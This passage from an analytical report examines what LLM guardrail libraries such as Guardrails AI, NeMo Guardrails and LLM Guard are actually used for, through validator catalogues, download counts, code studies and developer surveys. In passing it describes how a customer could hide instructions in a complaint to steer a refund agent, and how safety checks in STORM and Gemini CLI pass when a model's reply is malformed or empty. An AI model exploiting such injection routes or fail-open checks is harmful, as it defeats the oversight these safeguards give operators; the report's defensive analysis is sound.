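The makers' plans also converged. While Guardrails AI moved from structure to risk, Yaremchuk was planning to strengthen quality checking in LLM Guard, a security product, by improving its evaluation of outputs and its handling of hallucination. A library's original purpose explains which checks came first and perhaps which are best, but it describes the whole package less accurately with each release.

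Academic descriptions of Guardrails AI add less to the maker's own account than they seem to. Dong, Mu and colleagues described the package in 2024 in the same words as the alpha README, so the two are not independent sources. The 2026 paper on robotics-inspired guardrails uses the label "programmable safety frameworks", which resembles the company's later marketing, but its description is close to what Rajpal was offering in early 2023. Both papers cover what the package can do, and a developer who installs it may use only a small part of that.

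## What the packages contain and how often they are downloaded

In July 2026, PyPI listed 76 projects under Guardrails AI's account. Of these, 65 are the same validators that appear in *The Guardrails Hub*, the company's public catalogue. The catalogue had 50 at its launch in February 2024, according to the press release on TMCnet. The other 11 projects are the core library, four packages for the Snowglobe simulator, five that hold shared types or connect to a server, and the company's copy of jsonformer, the constrained-decoding package.

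### The catalogue, sorted

Going by the published descriptions, 18 of the 65 validators in Guardrails AI's catalogue are format checks, the same number as the clear harm checks and fewer than the quality checks. Guardrails AI has had more than three years to add more format checks if developers mostly wanted them, so this mix suggests that they don't.

| Kind | Number | Validators |
|---|---|---|
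| Format | 18 | contains-string, cucumber-expression-match, ends-with, has-url, lowercase, one-line, reading-time, regex-match, two-words, uppercase, valid-choices, valid-html, valid-json, valid-length, valid-open-api-spec, valid-range, valid-sql, valid-url |
| Quality | 23 | competitor-check, endpoint-is-reachable, extracted-summary-sentences-match, gibberish-text, llm-critic, logic-check, politeness-check, provenance-embeddings, provenance-llm, provenance-nli, qa-relevance-llm-eval, quotes-price, redundant-sentences, relevancy-evaluator, response-evaluator, responsiveness-check, restrict-to-topic, saliency-check, similar-to-document, similar-to-previous-values, sky-validator, valid-address, wiki-provenance |
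| Harm | 18 | bert-toxic, bias-check, detect-jailbreak, detect-pii, detect-prompt-injection, detect-system-prompt-leakage, exclude-sql-predicates, guardrails-pii, llamaguard-7b, nsfw-text, presidio-gliner-pii, profanity-free, prompt-injection-detector, secrets-present, shieldgemma-2b, toxic-language, toxic-language-llm, web-sanitization |
| Doubtful | 6 | ban-list, internal-domains, mentions-drugs, reading-level, sensitive-topics, unusual-prompt |

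The six doubtful packages have descriptions that fit more than one kind. `ban-list` blocks words that the developer supplies, which could be slurs or the names of discontinued products. `mentions-drugs` rejects any drug name, but its description gives no reason, and the description of `sensitive-topics` doesn't name the topics. `internal-domains` finds a company's internal web domains in an output. The Hub labels it "Data Leakage", but its description doesn't mention leaks. `unusual-prompt` looks for "unusualness and trickery", and only the trickery sounds like an attack. `reading-level` calculates a US school grade for the text, which one could treat as a number in a range or as a judgement about whether the reader will understand it.

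Even if all six were format checks, the total would be 24, or 37% of the catalogue. Five of them (all but the reading level) could plausibly be harm checks. That would make 23 harm checks and leave 42 validators, nearly two-thirds, whose purpose is to make an application work. The catalogue therefore fits the weaker claim that use is mostly not about preventing harm much better than the claim that use is mostly about format.

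A few of the clearer placements are also debatable. A check for profanity counts as harm and a check for politeness counts as quality, though the difference between them is small. `responsiveness-check` has the same description as `politeness-check`, "Ensure generated output is polite", which looks like a copying mistake, but both would be quality checks anyway.

Sorting validators by description is more reliable than using the company's own labels. The Hub gives each validator one or more of eight "risk categories", which include Formatting, Factuality and Brand risk, so even a validator that passes only lowercase text counts as addressing a risk. The company uses the word this broadly when it promises in its README to reduce "specific types of risks". Llama Guard, whose categories include violent crimes, has the same label as the politeness check, Etiquette. `has-url`, which just requires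 a text to contain a web address, is labelled Code Exploits.

Counting validators also gives equal weight to packages that do nearly the same job. The catalogue has three for toxic language, three for personal data and two for prompt injection, plus Llama Guard and the similar ShieldGemma. There are several of each because none is fully reliable, whereas one validator is enough to check whether a text parses as JSON. Merging the near-duplicates would cut the harm checks from 18 to 12. The format checks would shrink too, because `regex-match` could do the same text checks as at least six others, including `lowercase`, `one-line` and `two-words`. The packages also differ in popularity, presumably by a lot, since one of them, `sky-validator`, rejects negative statements about a single company, Sky Electric.

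### Format checks in the core library

The count's larger omission is schema enforcement, which is in the core library and has no validator of its own. The kettle shop's refund class uses four validators, two for format and two for harm. Its schema adds eight more tests of form, because the library also checks whether each of the four fields is present, whether the order number and the note are text, whether the amount is a number and whether the reason is one of three words. None of these tests requires an extra package, and the list of reasons saves the shop from installing `valid-choices`. A simpler schema, like the species and name in the company's pet example, uses no validators and checks only form.

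The core library's dependencies, the other packages it needs to run, also suggest that its main use is checking format. DepScope, a service that publishes data about software packages, lists 27 that are always installed with version 0.10.0, from April 2026. They include Pydantic and two others, one that tests JSON against a schema and one that reads XML, the basis of RAIL. None of them detects toxic language or personal data, so a developer who installs Guardrails AI without adding anything gets a tool for checking format.

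The catalogue is therefore better evidence of what Guardrails AI thought developers would want besides a schema than of what developers do most often. For example, a team might run a schema check on every reply but a toxicity check only on the few that go to customers.

### What other platforms took up

Outside companies have also chosen which parts of the library to connect to their products, and LlamaIndex treated it as a tool for formatting output. LlamaIndex's *Output Parsing Modules*, part of the documentation on structured outputs, describes Guardrails as a package for "specification/validation/correction of output schemas". The integration can add formatting instructions to a prompt and parse the reply.

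In that integration, LlamaIndex's *Guardrails* marks the two methods that build the parser from a RAIL file or RAIL text as deprecated since version 0.8.46. The parser itself is not marked as deprecated, and developers can still give it a guard built another way. LlamaIndex seems to be moving away from RAIL more than from schema checking. PyPI's *llama-index-packs-llama-guard-moderator* also marks LlamaIndex's ready-made package for harm checks with Llama Guard as deprecated and unmaintained.

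LangChain, another framework for building applications on language models, also classified Guardrails as an output parser. LangChain's *output_parsers* lists the Guardrails parser alongside others that turn a reply into JSON or a Pydantic object. However, LangChain also published a starter project built on this parser, and according to LangChain's *Guardrails*, the project's default example "protects against profanity". An output parser receives the model's finished reply, so it can check for harm as easily as it can check against a schema. LangChain's and LlamaIndex's classification of the library is therefore weaker evidence of how it is used than it first seems.

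Databricks, a data and AI company, made nearly the opposite selection for MLflow, an open-source platform for developing and evaluating AI applications. Databricks' *Guardrails AI scorers* lists six validators that MLflow users can run as scorers to grade outputs. Five check for harms: toxic language, sexually explicit content, jailbreaks, personal data, and secrets such as passwords for other software. The sixth checks quality by detecting gibberish, and none of the six checks format.

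Databricks' choice suits a scorer, which goes through a set of example outputs and returns a verdict on each but doesn't repair anything. Teams have little need for a scorer to find broken JSON, because the next program usually fails to read it. A scorer is more useful for finding insults, which don't cause an error message. The selection shows that at least one large platform wanted Guardrails AI for its harm checks, but not how many of the platform's customers run them.

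NeMo Guardrails also has an integration with Guardrails AI. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list a fix to this integration that lets a conversation script read whether a Guardrails AI check passed. A developer who uses the integration installs both libraries and adds to both download counts.

### Download figures

Three download figures are available for Guardrails AI. The earliest comes from the company's 2024 press release. The others are DepScope's weekly count from spring 2026 and a monthly count that Harvey gave when it announced its purchase of the company. NeMo Guardrails has a more detailed record on the *nemoguardrails* page of pepy.tech, which tracks PyPI downloads and includes automated traffic. The site also covers LLM Guard, Protect AI's security toolkit.

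Instructor, which does only structured output, advertises its download count on its front page. The count is lowest in the December 2024 version on GitHub (*Instructor, The Most Popular Library for Simple Structured Outputs*), higher in the spring 2025 version on PyPI (same title), and highest in the description of version 1.11.3, released in September 2025.

| Package | Downloads | Date | Source |
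|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | Over 10,000 a month | February 2024 | TMCnet |
| Guardrails AI | 54,486 in a week | Early May 2026 | DepScope |
| Guardrails AI | Over 250,000 a month | September 2026 | Harvey |
| NeMo Guardrails | 479,164 in 30 days | Late 2026 | pepy.tech |
| LLM Guard | 266,751 in 30 days | Undated | pepy.tech |
| Instructor | Over 600,000 a month | December 2024 | GitHub |
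| Instructor | Over 1 million a month | Spring 2025 | PyPI |
| Instructor | Over 3 million a month | September 2025 | Instructor |

Harvey's download figure is believable, even though Harvey had a reason to make its new purchase look popular. DepScope's weekly count from four months earlier works out to about 234,000 downloads over 30 days.

On these figures, Guardrails AI is too small for its typical use to dominate the total downloads of the three guardrail libraries. It has 250,000 downloads, about a third of the 746,000 that NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard have combined. Even if every Guardrails AI download was for format checking, about a third of the other two libraries' downloads would also have to be for format checking before it made up half of the total. That seems unlikely, because LLM Guard's maker sold it as security and NVIDIA's researchers intended NeMo Guardrails mainly for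 controlling conversations.

Including Instructor changes the answer completely. It checks a model's output and asks again if the check fails, so it arguably meets the definition of a guardrail library. At 3 million downloads a month, it would make up about three-quarters of the combined total, even though its figure is more than a year older than some of the others. But its makers describe it as a tool for getting reliable JSON, so someone measuring guardrail adoption would probably leave it out. Its downloads are decent evidence that developers need structured output more often than they need to prevent harm, and suggest that developers meet much of that need with software that doesn't have "guardrail" in its name.

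### What a download counts

PyPI doesn't show download counts on its project pages, partly because it considers them too inaccurate. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains why. The standard installer, pip, keeps copies of packages it has downloaded, so repeat installations may not be counted. Mirrors, servers that hold copies of PyPI's packages, can raise or lower the count. Scripts can inflate it, sometimes deliberately.

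Automated builds probably affect the download count most for a library like Guardrails AI. Suppose the kettle shop's developers change their code 20 times a day, and each change starts a test run that installs every package from scratch. The shop then downloads the library 600 times a month for a single application. About 420 such shops would account for all of Harvey's 250,000. Caching the packages could cut the shop's count to almost nothing without changing how it uses the library.

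Some downloads involve no user. pepy.tech lists 1,569 downloads for *piiguardrails*, a new package, all from the previous 24 hours, with between 227 and 297 for each of its six versions. People who want a package install the latest version, so this even spread looks like mirrors and security scanners collecting everything PyPI publishes. This background traffic continues for years. *cloud-guardrails*, a little-used package, had 347 downloads in a month, scattered across old versions, according to pepy.tech.

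Downloads of NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, by contrast, are concentrated in a few versions. Two versions accounted for about 61% of NeMo Guardrails' downloads over the latest quarter. LLM Guard's final version accounted for the same share of its downloads, and the two versions before it made up most of the rest. This concentration suggests that most of the traffic comes from real projects whose builds specify a particular version. It doesn't show how many projects there are, or whether anyone still looks at the results.

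A large download total may come from a few systems. *pydantic-ai-shields*, a guardrail add-on for the agent framework Pydantic AI, had 246,634 downloads in 30 days according to pepy.tech, nearly the same as Harvey's figure for Guardrails AI. But it had only about 2,900 on the latest day, roughly a third of its daily average. A large group of independent users would normally produce a steadier count, although a weekend might explain part of the dip.

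Indirect dependencies add downloads by people who never chose the library. Installing Guardrails AI also downloads Pydantic unless a copy is already there, and a popular application that required Guardrails AI would raise the Guardrails AI count in the same way. Direct installations don't always show what the library is used for either. Databricks tells MLflow users to install the core `guardrails-ai` package before running a scorer, so a team that only wants to measure toxic language downloads all the schema-validation code and is counted the same as a team that uses it.

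On May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the Guardrails AI package, and PyPI quarantined it. OSV's security notice *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026) advises users to move to version 0.10.2 or back to 0.10.0. A quarantine prevents installations, and the clean-up afterwards causes extra ones. Because the attack happened between DepScope's count and Harvey's, the small rise from about 234,000 to 250,000 downloads a month isn't reliable evidence that use grew.

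Separate download counts for each validator would come much closer to a direct measure. Anyone can get them by searching PyPI's public download logs for package names such as `guardrails-ai-valid-json` and `guardrails-ai-toxic-language`, but nobody appears to have published the results. The logs record which installer made each download, so an analyst could remove known mirroring software. Counting only pip downloads would exclude the many developers who now install packages with uv, a newer tool, and would still include automated builds, which also use pip.

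Such counts would still be hard to interpret. If each of the 65 validators received the same background traffic as cloud-guardrails, together they would collect about 22,500 downloads a month even if nobody used them. Background traffic could make up almost all the downloads of the less popular ones. Comparing `valid-json` with `toxic-language` would also leave out everyone who enforces a schema through the core library, so a lead for `toxic-language` wouldn't prove that harm checks were more common. A lead for `valid-json` would be stronger evidence that format checks were more common, because the comparison would undercount them.

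### A test from the model providers

In 2024, OpenAI began enforcing developers' schemas as the model generated its output, and other providers now offer similar features. If people had installed guardrail libraries mainly to enforce schemas, many could now do without the libraries, and demand should have weakened.

Monthly downloads of Guardrails AI rose about 25-fold between February 2024, before OpenAI's change, and September 2026. At first glance, this counts against schema enforcement as the main use.

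Instructor also grew, although it does nothing but structured output and so should have suffered more from provider schemas than any other library. Its advertised downloads rose from 600,000 to 3 million a month in the nine months after December 2024. The exact timing is uncertain because projects update such figures irregularly, but both date from after OpenAI's change. If provider schemas didn't shrink Instructor, the fact that Guardrails AI didn't shrink either can't show that its users wanted something other than structured output.

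A little arithmetic shows what the test lacks. Let *s* be the share of Guardrails AI's early-2024 downloads that were for schema enforcement, *d* the share of those that provider features replaced, and *G* the growth that the library would otherwise have had. The ratio of later to earlier downloads is then

*G* × (1 − *s* × *d*) = 25.

Suppose the providers replaced half of all schema use. If schema enforcement was 80% of the total, the bracket equals 0.6 and the library would otherwise have grown about 42-fold. If it was 20%, the bracket equals 0.9 and the library would otherwise have grown about 28-fold. Both are possible in a market growing this fast, so without a separate estimate of *G*, the download totals are about equally consistent with a library used mostly for schemas and one used mostly for something else.

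Several changes may have driven the growth. Many more developers were building on language models in 2026 than in early 2024, and more of them had automated builds. Coding agents that set up a fresh environment for each task may also have added installations that no person requested. Guardrails AI added validators and began to emphasise risk, which could have attracted users who wanted harm checks while some earlier users left.

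It is also possible that provider schemas don't replace these libraries much. According to its description, Instructor lets developers use the same code for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and local models, with retries and partial results while the model is still writing. Providers don't enforce schemas perfectly, but even if they did, a developer who wants to switch providers without rewriting a program would have a reason to keep Instructor. Guardrails AI can likewise pass its schema to a provider and check the reply afterwards. If provider schemas replace little of the libraries' use, *d* is small, and the test has little power whatever people use the library for.

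Monthly download counts, which PyPI's logs should contain, would make a better test than the three scattered figures, which could hide a slump in late 2024 and a later recovery. An analyst could compare Guardrails AI with LLM Guard, which provider schemas could do little to replace, over the year before OpenAI's change and the year after it. If both libraries had been growing at similar rates and Guardrails AI then fell behind, the gap would give a rough lower limit on how much of its use had been schema enforcement. Other events would blur the comparison, including the launch of Guardrails Hub and Protect AI's purchase of LLM Guard, both early in 2024. The test can't include the individual validators, which became ordinary public packages only in 2026, long after the providers' change.

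## What public source code shows

Source code, unlike a download count, shows which checks a developer put into a program and what happens when one fails. Several research teams have read the code of real applications on GitHub, the main public host for software projects, though none set out to study guardrail libraries.

### Approvals, sandboxes and logins

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers test and restrain 157 open-source agents. Each project had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) in May 2026 and let a model take actions such as running commands or editing files. Reviewers used the code, settings, tests and documentation to record where each agent could act, what limits applied, what the tests covered and which routes from the model to an action looked risky.

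Most of the projects had some protection against harmful actions. Of the 148 whose agents could run commands, 137 had some form of approval or authorization and 103 had a sandbox, which confines a command to one part of the computer. Of the 155 in which passwords or access keys could leak, 99 had code to manage or redact them. Of the 157 projects, 95 had tests for security or safety, but only 8 had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

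Guardrail libraries supply few of these protections. In an approval step, a person decides whether a command may run, whereas a validator checks a piece of text. The closest match is redacting secrets, for which Guardrails AI has a validator. Dai and colleagues do not name any guardrail library. Their results suggest that agent developers do a good deal to prevent harm, but mainly by limiting what the agent can do.

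The study doesn't show how many of the 157 projects validate output against a schema, because it has no category for that. Dai and colleagues drew their categories mostly from research on agent security, where a missing reason code in a refund record would hardly count as a problem. Conventional tests, which 137 projects had, would include tests of the code that parses replies as well as tests of storage and user settings.

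*Rising Fast, Prone to Risk* (Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) also does not record content filters or output validation. It covers 89 applications with more than 1,000 stars each, and its security data include logins, access control, logging and the collection of usage data. Twenty applications had no access control, including two that supported several users, and only one offered two-factor authentication. One attribute in the study is called "Structured Output Generation", but it refers to producing documents with a fixed layout, such as résumés.

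Their figures do suggest a need for one kind of harm check. Of the 89 applications, 54 let users upload personal files and 79 used access keys for models, which are usually hosted by an outside company, so at least 44 did both. A scanner for personal data, like LLM Guard's Anonymize, would make sense in many of those, but nobody counted how many had one.

### Programs that expect structure

*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine coding patterns that make programs that call models less reliable. One of them, "No Structured Output", occurs when a program treats a reply as structured data although nothing in the call enforces a structure. The kettle shop would have this fault if it only asked for a refund record in the prompt and then read `amount` from the reply. The paper recommends using the model provider's own schema setting and then checking the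 result, so a developer could fix the fault without a guardrail library.

Their detector reads Python files one at a time without running them. It finds calls that generate text, then looks in the same file for a response format, a schema, an output parser or some other local check. If it finds none, it flags the call. Across 692 projects and 171,194 files, it flagged 3,495 calls in 302 projects, or 43.6% of the total. (The number of projects is slightly doubtful. The team describes combining 500 projects with 100 from an earlier study and removing 8 duplicates, which makes 592.)

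To measure accuracy, annotators labelled 381 files by hand without seeing the detector's results. The detector reported the fault 30 times and was right 26 times, a precision of 87%. It found 26 of the 34 real cases, a recall of 76%. Because there were only 30 reports, the true precision could plausibly be between about 70% and 95%. Many of the errors occur because the detector reads one file at a time. If the shop's developer enforced the schema in a shared file that the whole program used, the detector could flag a sound call.

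The 43.6% is the share of projects with at least one flagged call, so it can include projects that enforce schemas everywhere else. The remaining projects may enforce a structure, want only prose, or call models in ways the detector can't recognise. The figure is still decent evidence that structured-output validation is needed, since it suggests that a large minority of projects read a model's reply as data in at least one place without securing its format. No comparable study counts the projects that needed a harm check and lacked one.

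*From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) analysed 2,163 prompt templates, which are prompts with blanks for the program to fill in, from a January 2024 snapshot of public projects. A language model labelled the templates' parts. About 40% of the templates specified an output format or style, a category that also includes tone. JSON was the most common format apart from ordinary text.

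JSON templates may be a fairly small group even though they are the most common. Mao and colleagues divide them into three types, with shares of 36.21%, 19.83% and 43.97%. These percentages are consistent with as few as 116 templates (42, 23 and 51), about 5% of the full set. Templates in the 36.21% group specify JSON output without naming any fields. With a refund prompt written that way, the model might return `amount` one day and `refund_total` the next, and a payment program that expects one name would fail on the other.

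About 36% of all templates also set constraints on the answer, and nearly half of those constraints were about what to leave out. Mao and colleagues sorted these exclusions into five groups, covering problems such as invented answers, irrelevant material and extra text around the output. None of the groups concerned abusive language or personal data. The closest to a harm check was an instruction never to write any database query except SELECT, which reads data without changing it. A validator that enforced this would closely resemble `exclude-sql-predicates`.

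The lack of any mention of harm is weaker evidence than it seems. Sorting thousands of instructions into five groups can hide a rare kind. Providers also train their models to avoid abusive text, so a developer has less reason to write an instruction against it than to specify the kettle shop's field names, which that training doesn't cover.

### Checks that developers wrote themselves

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting format checks. It examines 40 popular open-source agents and identifies 496 places where the program calls a model and acts on the reply. AI agents extracted the constraints that each program placed on its calls, and human reviewers checked the work, making 17,428 judgements. This produced 5,017 constraints, some enforced by code and others only requested in the prompt. The table lists the kinds of code that handle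 replies.

| What the code does | Constraints | Agents (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts and tidies the usable part | 557 | 36 |
| Handles errors and retries | 479 | 38 |
| Tests the reply against a schema or type | 284 | 32 |
| Assembles streamed text | 228 | 27 |
| Requires approval before the output is used | 185 | 27 |
| Tests for a permitted value or range | 114 | 24 |

Schema, type, list and range tests make up 398 (22%) of the 1,847 constraints in the table, more than twice the number of approval steps. Much of the other code also performs functions that guardrail libraries offer. Extracting JSON from a reply that contains other text is the parsing step in Guardrails AI's loop, and some retries resemble re-asking, although others only handle failed connections.

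None of the categories is a test for toxic text or personal data. However, 17 of the agents used a model's verdict or score to decide what the program did next. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check of this kind, in which a model judges whether an action complies with a security policy.

Developers can evidently do all this structural validation without a guardrail library. UFO, an agent that operates Windows programs, validates its replies with Pydantic alone. Weng and colleagues mention NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard only when discussing earlier research. But they grouped constraints by what the code did, not by which package supplied it, so some of the 40 agents could be using a guardrail library that the paper doesn't identify.

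In two of the programs, safety depends on how the code handles the format of a model's reply. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests an answer of "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case or refuses to answer. Gemini CLI's policy check allows the action when the model's reply is empty or doesn't parse. Both safety checks would work better if the code also checked the reply's format and rejected the topic or action when that simple check failed. Counting validators by their descriptions would put this added check under format, even though its purpose is safety.

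The two studies of agents also both leave out chatbots that only produce text, and their samples overlap (both include Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex and OpenHands). An insult matters more in a shop's chatbot than in a coding agent's log, so these samples probably contain fewer toxicity checks than a sample of customer-facing chatbots would.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to count how many projects import Guardrails AI, NeMo Guardrails or LLM Guard and record which checks they turn on. Such a study would test the claim that these libraries are mainly used for format checking more directly than any of the evidence above, and most of the methods it would need already exist.

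The first difficulty is finding enough projects that use the libraries. If one in 200 public projects that call a model used one of the three libraries, a random sample of 10,000 such projects would contain about 50 users. If 60% of those 50 used only format checks, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 370 users. An analyst would therefore want a random sample to estimate how common the libraries are, and a separate search for their package names to learn how projects use them.

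Both samples should include obscure projects. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), a study of the files that configure coding agents, shows one way to do this. It sampled 10,008 repositories from four popularity bands, the lowest with 10 stars or fewer and the highest with more than 1,000.

Next, the analyst would compare the packages each project declares with those it imports. *ADK Arena* (2026) did this for 51 toolkits for building agents, separating packages that were both declared and imported from those that were only declared or only imported. A project that lists `guardrails-ai` among its requirements but never imports it has probably abandoned the library or never used it. An import without a declaration can also mislead, because the library's import name is `guardrails`, and a developer may have given that name to a folder of home-made checks. A search for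 direct imports could also miss the projects that use the library through another package, such as LangChain with its Guardrails parser.

Software could draw up the first list. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on automated analysis of agents' code, cites two scanners that inventory a project's AI components, Cisco's AI BOM and Drako. Both would still need extending to record individual validators.

Where the validators appear depends on the library:

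- For Guardrails AI, the analyst would look for validators attached to a guard or to the fields of a Pydantic class, and for `format` attributes in RAIL files. Guardrails AI's separate packages make installed validators easy to list, but a project can install one and never attach it.
- For NeMo Guardrails, the configuration files matter more than the Python code. As *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) notes, the Colang configuration determines whether an evaluation takes place.
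- For LLM Guard, the analyst would read the lists of scanners that the program applies to inputs and outputs.

The analyst should also record what each check does on failure. A toxicity validator set to `noop`, for instance, monitors toxic text but does not block it. If the developer left out the setting, the behavior depends on the library version, because the default changed in version 0.6. The exact version is often missing. In *ADK Arena*'s 51 toolkits, only 35% of the dependency entries named one, and about a quarter set no version limit.

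The choice of what to count could decide the result. Take the refund class, with its four validators and the eight tests that its schema adds:

| Unit of counting | Format | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Named validators | 2 | 2 |
| All tests, including those from the schema | 10 | 2 |
| Fields with at least one such test | 4 | 1 |
| Projects with at least one such test | 1 | 1 |

The same few lines of code can show a tie or a five-to-one lead for format checks, depending on what the analyst counts. Counting projects is probably fairest, because it stops one long schema from outweighing dozens of short programs. The analyst could then report how many projects use only format checks, only harm checks, only quality checks, or a mixture. Two people should sort a sample independently, because the category of a borderline validator such as `ban-list` depends on the words the developer supplied. In public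 code, the analyst can often read those words and decide which category applies.

Even a careful count of checks would show little about how well they work. In Weng and colleagues' study, 82% of call sites had checks in code both before and after the call. When the team compared the code with a separate list of what each call needed, only 26 of 492 call sites met every requirement.

### Code that the count would miss

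Private code is the largest omission, and leaving it out probably understates the share of harm checks. Of the 89 applications that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues studied, 52 supported only a single user. If a program that someone runs on their own laptop produces an insult, only that person sees it. A bank's assistant is used by thousands of strangers, and the bank has to consider its legal risk.

Companies can also run checks outside the application, for example in a gateway, a server that all of a company's requests to models pass through. A filter for personal data placed there covers every program at once. A refund schema is useful only to the refund program, so it tends to stay in that program's code. Cloud services and model providers also add filters. Dai and colleagues warn that their method can't detect hosted services or controls on the provider's side. This again hides more harm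 checks than format checks, particularly because a provider's schema setting usually leaves a visible line in the code.

Most of the format checks that Weng and colleagues found were hand-written, so a count of library imports would miss them and greatly understate how often developers check structure. That omission would not distort findings about what people use guardrail libraries for.

Demonstration projects are the hardest to handle because they import the library and turn validators on. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues removed 20 tutorials from their 312 candidates, even though every candidate had more than 1,000 stars. Less popular repositories probably include many more, and people who follow a tutorial tend to copy its first example. For Guardrails AI, that example has usually been a format check, so copies of the company's guides could put format checks in the majority even if hardly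 any working applications used them. The analyst could reduce the problem by ignoring example and test folders and reporting separately on projects that developers have kept updating for several months.

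## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Researchers have to ask developers which problems bothered them most and why they chose one tool over another, because source code can't show this. The surveys so far suggest that developers worry more about getting correct, usable output than about preventing harm. They provide much less evidence about guardrail libraries, because hardly anyone has asked about those directly.

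### What developers wanted in 2023

The first direct evidence of demand comes from *We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 51 users of an internal platform for trying out prompts at one large technology company, presumably Google, where all seven authors work. The survey ran in autumn 2023 and was limited to people who had worked on at least three prompts, which excluded casual chatbot users. Thirty of the respondents were software engineers.

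Each respondent could describe up to three real situations in which they wanted to constrain a model's output. They also rated how exactly the model had to follow the constraint and how much it mattered to their work. The researchers sorted the resulting 134 use cases into categories, some into more than one. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Constraint | Use cases | Example |
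|---|---|---|
| Set format or template | 35 | Meeting notes in Markdown |
| Choice from a list | 32 | A student's answer is right, wrong or uncertain |
| Valid JSON | 22 | A quiz with named fields for the question and answers |
| Length | 22 | A video title of at most 100 characters |
| Leave out certain terms, items or actions | 11 | No personal data |
| Stay truthful and grounded | 11 | A summary with facts but no opinions |
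| Style, tone or persona | 9 | No technical jargon |
| Code grammar or dialect | 6 | SQL in one particular dialect |
| Add nothing unrequested | 6 | No advice at the end of a summary |
| Include certain terms | 3 | An email that thanks the manager |
| Stay on topic | 3 | A telecom company's chatbot discusses only that company |

The first four rows are effectively format checks, though they aren't labeled that way. The other seven rows total 49, so at least 85 of the 134 use cases (63%) involved format, even if none of those 49 overlapped with a format request.

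Most of the reasons respondents gave were about saving work. They described testing prompt after prompt to get the right format, requesting several replies until one was valid, and writing code to clean up the output. One estimated the possible saving at "dozens of hours of work per week". Others needed text to fit a box on a screen, or wanted to change models without redoing the formatting.

Respondents rarely mentioned preventing harm. One wanted to exclude personal data, and the researchers put that request in the same group of 11 as a request to leave out standard HTML boilerplate. Another mentioned offensive words as an example of a rule that is easier to write in a prompt than to set with a button. Safety and privacy together are one of the twelve benefits the paper lists. Harm prevention therefore probably accounts for fewer than one in ten use cases.

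The wording of the question made this result more likely, though. Someone asked how they would like to "constrain the model output" will think of JSON sooner than of preventing insults. Liu and colleagues didn't ask what could go wrong if the output reached the public, and many respondents may have been working on prototypes whose output never would.

Respondents were also describing the models of 2023. Those models had become better at producing valid JSON on request, but respondents wanted a guarantee that it would contain the right fields. The researchers suggested that model providers add a separate setting for output constraints, and OpenAI released something close to that the following August. If someone repeated the survey now, fewer people might ask for a guaranteed schema because they already have one.

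### What agent teams worry about

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked the broader question of how companies get agents to work at all. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and ran a public survey that received 306 responses. Their main analysis covers the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or a pilot. They recruited mostly through professional networks and events about agents, and they caution against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

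Reliability was the biggest problem. In the survey, 29 people ranked five groups of concerns. Eleven gave first place to "Core Technical Performance", which includes reliability, speed and the ability to handle more users. Five put compliance and user trust first, and one chose transparency and governance.

The ranking is a poor measure of concern about harm because it splits harm between categories. It groups security with testing and connecting to older systems, and privacy with compliance and user trust. A developer worried about prompt injection could not rank it separately from the difficulty of connecting to older systems. Broken JSON has no category of its own either, although it could be treated as a reliability problem.

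In interviews, teams said they put quality and correctness before security. Their three recurring reliability problems were too few test cases, more errors on complicated tasks, and difficulty fitting the agent into older systems, and malformed output was not among them.

Teams relied heavily on people to check outputs. Of the 31 who answered that question, 23 used human review, 16 used another model as a judge, and 13 used rules. Some interviewed teams had a model score each answer, then sent the doubtful ones to an expert and sampled the rest.

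These figures don't measure how many teams validated a schema. The researchers asked which methods gave respondents confidence that their system was "consistently producing high quality outputs", but the long list of answers had no entry for guardrails, schema checks or content filters. The "Grammar and Syntax Checks" option is about correct and clear language. The kettle shop's developer might have put the refund schema under "Domain-Specific Rules" or "Other", or not thought to mention it.

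Most of the surveyed agents also had less need for a structured final answer than the kettle shop does, because 62 of the 67 systems mainly served people and only 5 served other software. A nurse, for example, can read a paragraph about an insurance claim. But an agent may call several programs before it writes that paragraph, and each call needs its arguments in a set format.

These teams put quality first, but they also considered security. Pan and colleagues explain that teams often achieve it through the design of the whole system. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. Three ran them in a sandbox or simulation, one hid its production systems behind an intermediate layer, and one gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it.

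The kettle shop could do the same by letting its agent draft refunds that a clerk has to approve. A customer who hid instructions in her complaint could then cause a bad draft, but she would get the money only if the clerk mistakenly approved it. A team with this design may reasonably skip the check for prompt injection. Restricting what an agent can do replaces some harm checks, but it wouldn't keep an insult or a stranger's address out of the apology note if the shop sent that to the customer without review.

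This arrangement is also used in fairly sheltered systems. About half of the surveyed agents (35 of 67) served a company's own employees, and several interviewed teams had started internally because mistakes there were less serious. Yet 20 of 29 systems retrieved confidential data. One healthcare team protected its medical records partly through contracts that barred the model provider from training on them, a safeguard that a study of code would miss.

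### From needing structure to installing a library

The 2023 survey supports the claim that developers need structured output more often than harm prevention. It provides little evidence about guardrail libraries, because respondents mostly described home-made remedies: trial and error with prompts, a few worked examples in the prompt, and their own code for matching and filtering.

*A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (2024) describes how LangChain first offered ready-made parsers that worked with carefully written prompts, then added others that could retry or repair a bad reply. Model providers later introduced schema settings.

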